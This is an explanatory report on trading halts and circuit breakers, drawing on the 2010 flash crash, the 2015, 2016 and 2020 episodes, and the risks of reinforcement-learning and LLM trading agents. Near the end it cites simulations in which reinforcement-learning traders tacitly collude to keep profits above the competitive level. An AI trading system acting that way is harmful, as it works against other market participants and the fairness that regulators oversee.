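On 6 May most of the programs were apparently working as designed, so the human check fixed nothing and delayed the return of buyers. The supervisors could not be sure at the time that the programs were working correctly.

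### How one pause can lead to the next

Suppose ten market makers share a steady stream of sales equally. Each can absorb only so much, so the price falls faster when fewer of them are trading:

fall in price per minute = 10% ÷ number of market makers still trading

Two of them pause when the price falls by 1% a minute, three at 1.25% and five at 2%.

| Market makers trading | Fall per minute | Who pauses next |
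|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | The two with a 1% threshold |
| 8 | 1.25% | The three with a 1.25% threshold |
| 5 | 2% | The five with a 2% threshold |
| 0 | No buyers left | |

All ten leave, even though the sales never increased and half the firms would have tolerated twice the original fall. If the first two had set their thresholds at 1.1%, the price would have kept falling at 1% a minute and no firm would have paused.

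A threshold of 1.1% still wouldn't be safe, because if sales were 10% heavier, the price would fall by 1.1% a minute at the start and the same cascade would follow. Neither of the first two firms could have found the problem by testing its own system, because the cascade depended on other firms' thresholds.

Returning to the market is harder than leaving it. Suppose sales then ease by 10%, so that the price falls each minute by 9% divided by the number of firms trading. All ten firms could now trade comfortably, because the price would fall by only 0.9% a minute. But a firm that returned alone would face a fall of 9% a minute and pause again. The five most tolerant firms would have to return together to bring the fall below 2% a minute, so each of them can reasonably wait for the others.

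Berman said that firms had paused trading at different times and in different ways on 6 May. He compared them to spectators in a stadium, who can all see the field if everyone stands or everyone sits, but not if half stand and half sit.

Agreeing on one threshold would not be enough. If all ten firms in the example paused at 1%, they would all leave in the first minute, and nobody would be left to fill market orders that arrived afterwards. Firms can safely stop together only if the market stops too. US exchanges soon introduced halts for individual shares that were intended to ensure this.

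The example is also harsher than a real market because it has no outside buyers who come in when prices look cheap, as they eventually did on 6 May. The evidence that one real firm's pause led to another's is indirect. The SEC mostly analysed share trading minute by minute, which is too coarse to show the order in which systems paused within a few seconds.

### Did the sale cause the crash?

According to the official findings, the company's sale set off the crash in an already nervous market. CME Group objected the day after the findings came out, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, that the company made more than half of its sales while the price was rising, and that it accounted for less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

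Shares of volume are a poor measure of selling pressure when high-frequency traders are passing the same contracts to one another, so the net imbalance is a better one. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, by more than 15,000 accounts. During the fall, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than were bought by investors who intended to keep them. The company had sold about 35,000 by then. If it had not sold, and everyone else had behaved the same way, the two sides would have roughly balanced.

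The 9% rule may have caused the low share in the last few minutes. The algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of the new volume would be only 4.5%.

CME is right that the company's sales don't closely match the moves in the price. Berman accepted this and argued that the sale affected the price indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. This is plausible, though much harder to test than a direct effect. CME also had an interest in the answer, because the sale took place on its exchange. CME Group (2015) went further, saying that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the 2010 investigation, which found that buyers disappeared first in the E-mini and only later in shares.

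### Did the fastest traders run away?

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether firms that normally buy and sell all day behaved differently during the crash. They identified these firms from the previous three days' trading, calling the 16 busiest accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200 on a typical day, Market Makers. Then they measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second.

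The relationship did not change significantly for the High Frequency Traders while prices were falling, but it did for the Market Makers. So in the futures market, the fastest firms as a group seem to have traded much as usual. The market could run out of buyers even if they stayed, because their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. A sale of 75,000 contracts was more than 12 times the most that the two groups held between them on those days.

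A cap on holdings can have much the same effect as a pause. A firm that has bought all it is willing to hold can keep trading at full speed, but it has to sell a contract for each new one it buys. Shortly before the low, as the price fell again, the High Frequency Traders went further and sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

The study can't fully show who withdrew, because its data cover only completed trades and omit orders that firms cancelled before anyone traded against them. The data also combine the 16 accounts, so one firm's activity could hide another's withdrawal. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by reaching available orders before slower traders. In the published abstract, they say only that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern.

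### A broken link between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on arbitrage between markets. An arbitrageur who sees E-minis trading below the value of the underlying shares can buy the futures and sell either the shares or SPY, a large exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. These trades narrow the price gap and connect sellers of futures in Chicago with buyers of shares in New York.

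If arbitrageurs stop, the seller can rely only on buyers in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen find signs that this happened during the crash and that it can be extremely costly for a large seller. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right for a study of one event.

Their explanation fits what firms told the SEC. An arbitrageur needs to trust two prices and complete two trades, so a doubtful feed or a paused system on either side is enough to stop both trades. Supervisors could therefore watch arbitrage between markets as well as depth and spreads. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen compares the early signs to the mild tremors that precede an earthquake's damaging waves, and argues that cross-market arbitrage deserves closer monitoring.

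CME also preferred an explanation based on links between markets, but it blamed the exchanges' rules. When a share fell too fast, the New York Stock Exchange switched it to a slower mode, and Donohue believed that orders then went to other venues with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble entered the slower mode at 2:45:52, about 80 seconds before its low. But firms that had withdrawn told the SEC that the slower mode had worried them as a sign of volatility and had not stopped them from sending orders. The slower mode may have made some prices worse, but it doesn't explain why so many buyers left.

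### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in the UK, of helping to cause the crash. He had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis that he meant to cancel before anyone could trade with them. This is called spoofing, and its aim is to make other traders think many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to criminal charges on 9 November 2016, according to National Law Review's *Flash Crash Derivatives Trader Navinder Singh Sarao Settles Spoofing Case*. In a civil settlement that month he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, as the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports.

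Hedgeweek reports that the court found Navinder Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini's book and were worth roughly $170 million to more than $200 million. His program ran for over four hours that day and changed its orders more than 81,000 times. The orders may well have led traders whose programs compare the number of buyers and sellers to buy less.

But Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall and about five minutes before the low. He also admitted creating artificial prices on several other days, when the market didn't crash. The timing makes it unlikely that his orders were the main cause, though they may still have contributed, because damage to buyers' confidence could have outlasted them. FindKnowDo's legal commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* calls the CFTC's original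 causal claim unsupported, and notes that breaking the law on the day of the crash doesn't show that he caused it. His admission is also weak evidence of causation, because a settling defendant has reasons to accept the regulator's account of events he couldn't see himself.

These explanations can all be true. The company had sold as many contracts before without a crash, Sarao had spoofed on other days, and firms' systems had presumably paused in earlier bouts of volatility. The combination on 6 May seems to have been unusual. The company sold very fast when buyers were already scarce, and many firms that might have replaced those buyers then withdrew.

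### What a five-second pause says about human judgement

The five-second pause in E-mini trading was too short for traders to think through their decisions. Even the well-prepared staff at Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to decide to use their kill switch. A trader who was already watching the E-mini could perhaps have cancelled or sent an order in five seconds, but couldn't have worked out why the market was falling. People who favour pauses often cite the E-mini's recovery, but it doesn't prove that traders make better decisions when they have time to think.

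Donohue says the pause gave participants a chance to supply liquidity, but he doesn't say whether people or programs sent the new orders, and programs could have sent nearly all of them. The pause also interrupted the chain of stop orders, and the auction let buyers and sellers gather before anyone traded, which solves the problem of the lone firm in the ten-firm example. None of these benefits requires a person to decide anything during the pause.

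It is not certain that the pause caused the recovery. SPY turned at about the same moment without a pause of its own. It may have followed the futures, since arbitrage normally ties the two prices together, but bargain hunters may also have been about to step in anyway. Even so, without the pause the futures price would very probably have fallen further before recovering, because at 2:45:28 it was about to trigger more stop orders in a book with hardly any buyers.

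Two earlier human decisions affected the outcome more than anything a supervisor could have done at 2:45 p.m. People at CME had decided well in advance, without any pressure, that a six-point move was too far and a five-second pause was long enough. Someone at the mutual fund company had chosen an algorithm with no price limit.

The restarts in the share market are a better test of judgement under pressure, since supervisors had minutes instead of seconds to decide. The record is discouraging, because the worst prices came while many of them were still deciding. Still, nobody has shown that firms with automatic restarts did better that day, and a program that resumed trading at 2:46 might have bought shares on false data or had half of its trades cancelled.

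Stop Logic had paused the E-mini several times in the previous few years, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, when market conditions looked similar, according to the preliminary findings. Comparing what happened after those pauses with what happened after falls that just missed the six-point threshold would show much more about the value of a short pause than studying 6 May alone can.

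## Trading halts imposed by exchanges

When firms pause their programs separately, the first to return faces all the selling alone, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A trading halt avoids this by making all firms stop and return together. During the halt, staff can check prices and positions without worrying that someone will trade against their old quotes. Halts seem to have been much less effective when they stopped only part of a market, as in 2015 and 2016.

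### Restarting with an auction

After a halt, the exchange normally collects orders for a few minutes and then fills as many as it can at a single price. Suppose it halts trading in a share at $47.50. Some holders will sell 25,000 shares at any price, others will sell 10,000 at $48 or more, and others will sell 20,000 at $49 or more. Buyers will take 10,000 shares at up to $50, another 15,000 at up to $49, another 20,000 at up to $48 and another 30,000 at up to $47.

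| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares on offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10,000 | 55,000 | 10,000 |
| $49 | 25,000 | 55,000 | 25,000 |
| $48 | 45,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| $47 | 75,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The exchange reopens the share at $48, the price at which the most shares can trade. Without the halt, the 25,000 shares on offer at any price might have sold for much less while most of these buyers were still checking their data. But a halt gives buyers time to return and doesn't guarantee that they will. If only the $47 buyers take part in the auction, the share reopens at $47 or below.

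### Price bands for single securities

After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges began halting trading in individual shares. They later replaced those halts with limit up-limit down (LULD), which prevents trades outside a band around each security's recent price. The table shows how far the band extends above and below a reference price, according to the *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, which runs several US exchanges.

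| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Tier 1 covers the companies in two large-company indexes, the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, along with actively traded exchange-traded products. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else. The bands used to be twice as wide just after the open and just before the close, but the exchanges ended the doubling for some securities in February 2020.

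Under the LULD Plan, a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $50 can't trade below $47.50. If the lowest asking price falls to $47.50, the share enters a "limit state". Trading continues if buyers take, or sellers cancel, all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute halt, which it can extend by another five minutes. If the halt runs into the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange doesn't reopen the share and tries to complete a closing trade instead.

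Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the reference price moves to the average of the last five minutes' trades whenever that average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%. The bands therefore detect sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that lost 1% a minute would stay within 5% of its reference price and never trigger a halt, despite losing about 45% in an hour.

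In Europe, MiFID II requires each exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large, rapid price move, but lets it set its own thresholds. Many exchanges switch the share to a short auction instead of stopping trading completely. A halt on one European exchange doesn't automatically stop trading in the same share on others, whereas an LULD halt applies to every US exchange and off-exchange venue.

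*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that halts may not improve trading in the halted share, but help stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. If so, a study of halted shares alone would miss the main benefit.

### The 7%, 13% and 20% halts

The US also halts its whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. The EU has no common halt of this kind, but a 7% threshold would have been too high to stop Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022.

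| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms, describes the steps in a halt. A central data system checks the index every second. When the index has fallen 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, and each share's main exchange halts it. Options exchanges also halt trading. After 15 minutes, the main exchanges hold auctions, and the other exchanges resume trading each share only after it has reopened on its main exchange.

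Exchanges have changed the thresholds several times. The original 1988 rules set them in points of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, so as the market rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points halted trading even though it was about 4.5%. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second halt closed the market for the day.

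The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to halt the market in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. The current percentages are a compromise between those two experiences.

### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US shares fell sharply at the open and set off 1,278 limit up-limit down (LULD) halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products. Those products averaged more than three halts each, or at least 16 minutes without trading.

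Most of these products were exchange-traded funds. A market maker values such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it owns, and hedges by trading those shares or related futures. That morning, many of the shares had not opened on their main exchange. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff note whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that by 9:35, five minutes after the open, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, because its staff open some shares partly by hand on volatile days. The unopened shares could trade elsewhere, but market depth in exchange-traded products was more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes.

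Late openings can't fully explain the volatility. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq-listed share opened on time.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three S&P 500 funds. Spreads on SPY and a Vanguard fund were about six times their usual width. The third fund, IVV, had two halts, and between them its spread reached more than 250 times the average. Since all three track the same index, bad news about its companies can't explain the difference. The first halt may have driven market makers away from IVV, or they may have left first and caused the halt.

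Gerig and Murphy, two SEC economists, studied 926 funds, 231 of which had at least one halt, to find what the halted funds had in common. Halts were seven times as likely in the quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume as in the quarter with the smallest, and five times as likely in the quarter of funds that lost the most depth as in the quarter that lost the least. So heavy selling and a shortage of buyers both mattered. In one group of 20 similar funds, their model correctly separated every fund that had a halt from those that did not, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they fitted four variables to those 20 funds after the event.

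The market-wide halt never triggered. The official S&P 500 showed a fall of only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened in New York. At the prices people were paying, the shares held by SPY were down 8%. A market-wide halt at 7% might have given the remaining shares time to open and the funds' market makers time to value them. It might also have delayed the recovery, which came quickly without a halt, with SPY back above its opening price by 9:40.

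### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in the UK on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in under a minute. CME halted sterling futures, but the much larger spot market, where people exchange currencies directly, kept trading. The times and prices in the table come from *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks.

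| UK time | Futures | Spot price of £1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Trading | $1.26 |
| 00:07:15 | Ten-second halt begins | $1.24 |
| 00:07:34 | At the lowest price CME allows, about $1.22 | $1.20 |
| 00:07:41 | Still at that limit | $1.15 |
| 00:09:29 | Two-minute halt begins | Partly recovered |

The spot price fell 1.6% in the 12 seconds before the first halt and more than 7% in the 26 seconds after it began. Some market makers set their spot quotes from the futures price and hedge with futures, so the halt may have made them withdraw. Even after the halt ended, the futures price was of little use to them because it couldn't fall below $1.22, as the spot price had.

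But the halt began just as the pound reached $1.24, the price at which banks also had the most pounds to sell. They had sold options, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate, and needed to sell more pounds as the price fell. The BIS says nobody can separate the effect of the halt from that of the price moves just before it. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, is equally cautious. The E-mini's five-second pause in 2010 also stopped only one of several linked markets, and prices recovered, so a partial halt doesn't always make things worse.

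The spot currency market had no common halt. Currencies trade on 60 or 70 platforms, and no rule requires any of them to have a halt mechanism, so each firm used its own stops, which lasted between two and 30 minutes. Some programs restarted automatically, but many needed a manager's approval, and some of the staff on duty at that hour had little experience of trading sterling. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* concludes that banks and other dealers made the crash worse by withdrawing from the market.

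### March 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% halt stopped the US stock market four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On 16 March, most of these shares had not yet opened when the halt began. The index could hardly have fallen 7% by then if it had still used their previous closing prices, as it did in 2015.

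The link to futures worked less well. CME's staff stopped trading by hand after hearing on a conference call with the exchanges that the halt had begun. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The delay seems to have done no harm in March 2020, but a minute would have been far too long for sterling in 2016.

Before three of the four halts, E-mini futures had also fallen to their 5% overnight limit, so nobody could sell them at a lower price until the stock market opened. In October 2020 CME widened this limit to 7%. It also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, to give traders a reference price. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* says the halts worked well but asks for the futures and stock markets to coordinate before the daily open as well as after a halt. Optiver is a market maker, and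 market makers have to hedge between the two markets.

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its best evidence is that prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, when trading is usually most volatile, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The exchanges were also assessing their own rules, with help from firms that make money from trading under them.

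Its figures on the auctions are more persuasive. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January. After reopening, rising prices caused more LULD halts than falling prices did. The auctions also depended on a few firms. In almost every group of securities, the five most active firms had a larger share of trading in these auctions than in ordinary openings. If two or three of those firms had still been waiting for permission to restart, the auctions could have gone much worse.

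Shares reopened fastest on 18 March, and the Working Group suggests that what firms had learned from the earlier halts may have helped. It also points out that prices had fallen more gradually that day and that all the shares had been trading before the halt.

### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt may cause some of the selling that the halt is meant to interrupt. Suppose a fund must raise cash today. Selling now would cost it $10,000 because the market is thin, while being unable to sell because of a halt would cost it $100,000. It should sell now if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 10%. As prices approach the threshold for a halt, more funds decide to sell, and their sales make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

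*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how a market behaves as it nears the threshold for a trading halt. In the model, investors dislike owning shares they may soon be unable to sell, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers. Volatility rises steeply as the market approaches the threshold, and sharp falls become more likely than sharp rises. The researchers tested this on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility, trading volume and the risk of sharp falls all increased as the market got closer to the nearest threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

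This fits the theory, but a market that has just fallen 5% is likely to be volatile with or without a halt at 7%. The 3:25 p.m. cut-off allows a better test. A market that is down 6% is one percentage point from a halt at 3:24 and 14 points from one at 3:26. If fear of a halt is driving the sales, they should ease after the cut-off. The market has rarely been down that far at that time of day, so there are few cases to study.

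The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. But a magnet effect would only make reaching a threshold more likely, so these two days do not rule it out. From the start of the LULD system until the Working Group's report, the index fell at least 6% on only five days and at least 7% on four of them, which is too few days to show whether the effect exists. On 4 April 2025, after new US tariffs, the index closed down about 6% without a market-wide halt.

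China's experience suggests that a tight threshold is dangerous. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide halt triggered by a 5% move, then quickly abolished it after it triggered on two of its first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery (the process by which trading settles on a price) and increased volatility. Chen argues that a threshold should depend on how much a market normally moves. A 5% threshold equals two days' typical movement in a market that moves 2.5% a day, but five days' in one that moves 1%.

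*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds a related effect in shares with their own price ceilings. By one measure, the ceiling's pull was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of its halt threshold. This result comes from a small group of shares that hit their ceilings while the market was collapsing, so it may not apply to ordinary shares.

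Using a different trigger might weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that basing halts on volatility instead of price would do this. Chen would also like exchanges to look for direct signs of disorder, and saw no obvious ones as the market neared its thresholds in March 2020. Looking for such signs would be better in principle, but disorder is hard to measure quickly enough to act on. Spreads, for example, were narrow during the flash crash of 2010.

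*Circuit breakers and market runs* identifies a further difficulty, which is that an exchange cannot tell from orders why people are selling. A halt can usefully stop people who, like depositors in a bank run, sell early only because they expect others to sell later, but it hurts people who need to sell now.

### What studies of halts can show

A market-wide halt stops trading in every US share, so researchers have no similar share trading normally to use as a comparison. They can compare a halted day with another bad day, but the market fell less on the other day, or it would have halted too.

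*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* studies the March 2020 halts using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how one group changes after an event with how a similar group changes without it. The reliability of the result therefore depends on how well the groups match. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The researchers conclude that the halts helped.

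Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, also supports trading halts. According to Investment Executive, it found that returns stabilised and prices became more informative after the halts, although spreads widened. Wider spreads make trading more expensive, but that may be acceptable if the alternative is having no market makers.

LULD halts provide many more cases, but they also have a selection problem. Shares that left the limit state after 14 seconds may not be a fair comparison for shares that were halted at 15, because they may have left it when somebody bought them. Such shares would probably have recovered better even if no halt had been possible.

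Companies close to the boundary between the tiers would make a fairer comparison. The 990th and 1,010th largest US companies are similar, but the first would normally have a 5% band and the second a 10% band. If narrow bands help, the larger company should have fewer extreme prices and recover faster after a shock. Even this comparison wouldn't show whether market-wide halts help, because traders can still hedge with other shares when only one is halted.

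### Common halts or private stops?

Halting trading for everyone is a poor remedy for a fault at one firm. It stops thousands of programs that are working properly, and the faulty one may carry on when trading resumes. The firm's own limits and kill switch should stop the faulty program, and the exchange can cut off the firm if they fail. Price bands can limit the damage in the meantime. In 2012, Knight's trading moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%. Some of those moves might have triggered an LULD halt, but Knight would still have had to find the faulty order router.

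Firms' own stops work less well than exchange halts when many firms want to leave the market at once. The BIS warns that each firm may respond to flash crashes by making its stops more sensitive, which makes sense for that firm but could be bad for the market. Many of the firms that left the sterling market in 2016 told the BIS they were content with that decision, even though buying at the lowest prices would have been very profitable. A halt that applies to every firm doesn't change those incentives, but it removes the risk of being the only buyer to return.

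The evidence favours keeping market-wide halts for severe falls, with thresholds well outside a market's normal range, and coordinating them across shares, funds, options and futures. The evidence is much weaker on whether the threshold should be 7% or 10%, or whether the halt should last five minutes or 15. A 15-minute halt suits human supervisors better than a ten-second one, because many of the checks that firms had to make in 2010 take minutes.

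A program that trades a fund against futures needs an instruction for when only one of them halts, since otherwise it may keep trading the other with no way to hedge. If restarting a paused program requires a manager's approval, staff should ask for it as soon as a halt begins so the firm's orders are ready for the reopening auction.

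## Algorithms that learn and AI agents that trade

Most of the controls described so far date from a time when people wrote the rules that trading programs followed. Some strategies now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have produced the best results. AI agents go further by using a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, to read prices and news, choose trades and place orders.

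A firm can still cap these programs' orders and stop the programs from trading. But its staff may find it harder to test a program, notice that it has changed or recognise a fault. Many firms may also depend on the same few models.

### How much AI trades now

Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. ESMA reports that some firms already use reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no human involved.

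*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of US share trading. The estimate presumably counts any algorithm that uses machine learning somewhere, for example to forecast volume, so we can infer little from it about agents that choose trades by themselves.

Small investors already have such agents. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an AI agent to a separate account, where it can buy and sell shares without asking first. Customers get a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's executives said they had put enough guardrails in place, according to CNA's *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases*. But the company warns in its risk disclosures that agents' strategies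 can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", as The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports.

According to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), Robinhood had more than 150,000 of these accounts by September. Late that month, the company began offering agents to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026).

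There seems to be no documented case of AI agents causing a crash in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on LLM traders, describes flash crashes and simultaneous exits only as plausible risks. The evidence on how these agents behave together comes from simulations.

### Testing a strategy that nobody wrote

A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same inputs, so a firm can replay a bad day and see what the program would do. A reinforcement learning strategy can be just as repeatable once the firm stops training it, but it has no written rules that the firm could use to choose which situations to test.

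LLMs usually generate text with some randomness, so given the same inputs, an agent may sell on one run and hold on the next. If a firm tests an agent on 300 decisions and sees no bad orders, the true rate of bad orders could still be as high as about 1%, or about one a day at 100 decisions a day.

Wang and Saxena's experiment shows how much this can matter. They asked three LLMs, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, whether to buy, sell or hold in various market conditions, and collected nine answers for each condition. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents bought, sold or held with the same frequencies as in those answers. To see how much the results depended on chance, they resampled the nine answers 30 times. Depending on the sample, 800 agents using Google's model turned a large sale into a crash in 0% to 100% of runs.

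More testing would narrow that range at little cost, but it can't cover every input, because an agent that reads the news may face a situation nobody has imagined. A firm can reduce this problem by restricting what the agent reads and which instruments it may trade. ESMA notes that EU rules require trading algorithms to be testable and controllable, so a firm would struggle to justify using an agent that it couldn't show to be both.

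### Changes without a software release

When Knight's router malfunctioned in 2012, staff knew that they had installed new code. A strategy that keeps learning can change without anyone installing new code. If retraining makes its orders 0.5% larger each day, they will be about 3.5 times as large after 250 trading days, although no single day's change would look important.

ESMA warned in its February 2026 briefing that small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change in a model's output. Firms must test, approve and record material changes, and ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting after retraining a machine-learning component.

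A firm can guard against drift by comparing the current version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with yesterday's. If it retests whenever average order size has moved 10% from the tested version's, it will catch the drift in the example on day 20.

An agent can also change because the company that supplies its LLM updates the model, or because the agent keeps notes on past trades and consults them later. The trading firm can ask for a fixed version of the model and clear or freeze the notes. It then loses some of the benefit of an agent that adapts, but this is reasonable because the firm needs to know that the agent it runs is the one it tested.

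### Telling a fault from a strategy

A learned strategy may make a surprising trade without following any rule that anyone can state, whereas the supervisor of a conventional algorithm can at least ask someone which rule produced the trade.

EU rules require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This is a sensible minimum, but a general understanding of how a model learns isn't enough for a supervisor to judge whether to stop a particular sale.

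Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, give an example of a learned mistake that looks like prudence. They simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could either redeem their shares for 1 each or stay. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a cost, which leaves less for those who stay:

payoff from staying = 2 × strength of the economy × (50 − 1.25 × redemptions) ÷ (50 − redemptions)

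If the strength of the economy is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody redeems but 0.79 when the other 29 investors do. Each investor should therefore make the same choice as the others. A market maker deciding whether to keep quoting in a crash faces a similar decision.

The researchers trained 30 reinforcement-learning investors in 25 separate rounds of 500,000 episodes each. Then they changed the payoff so that the fund either succeeded or defaulted, and investors who stayed got nothing in a default. The average payoff stayed the same, so in theory the investors should not have behaved differently. But they learned to redeem even when the economy was strong and they would all have done better by staying.

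The cause was the way they learned from losses. After each attempt, an investor updated its estimate of what an action was worth:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose the fund has an 80% chance of success and nobody redeems, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would cut the investor's estimate of that value to about 0.94, below the 1 from redeeming. That happens only about once in 3,000 sets of five attempts, but training is long. The investor then redeems, and its estimate is corrected only if it happens to try staying again, which it does less and less often as training continues. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. The investor's redemptions also make staying less rewarding for everyone else.

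These learning programs were very simple, and a competent firm might well notice the problem, which researchers described in 2001. But a supervisor who saw one of the programs leave a healthy fund could easily mistake the move for caution.

The researchers also tested 30 LLM investors, all using the same DeepSeek model with the same instructions. Default risk didn't affect them. But when the best choice depended on what the others would do, some redeemed and some stayed, and each gave a coherent explanation. A supervisor reading one agent's explanation would therefore not have found a fault or been able to predict what the next agent would do.

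Learned behaviour can also be profitable for a firm but bad for the market. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports simulations in which reinforcement-learning traders kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. One way they did this was to trade cautiously unless the price suggested that a rival had stopped doing so. Loss limits and order-size limits are unlikely to catch this, because the programs make money by trading cautiously.

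### Do different firms' agents act alike?

If firms' programs make unrelated mistakes, one firm's bad sale may meet another's bad purchase. If they make the same mistake, adding more firms doesn't help much. For equally variable programs,

variance of the average error = variance of one program's error × (correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ number of programs)

If 100 programs are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is 1% of one program's variance. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, it is 50.5%.

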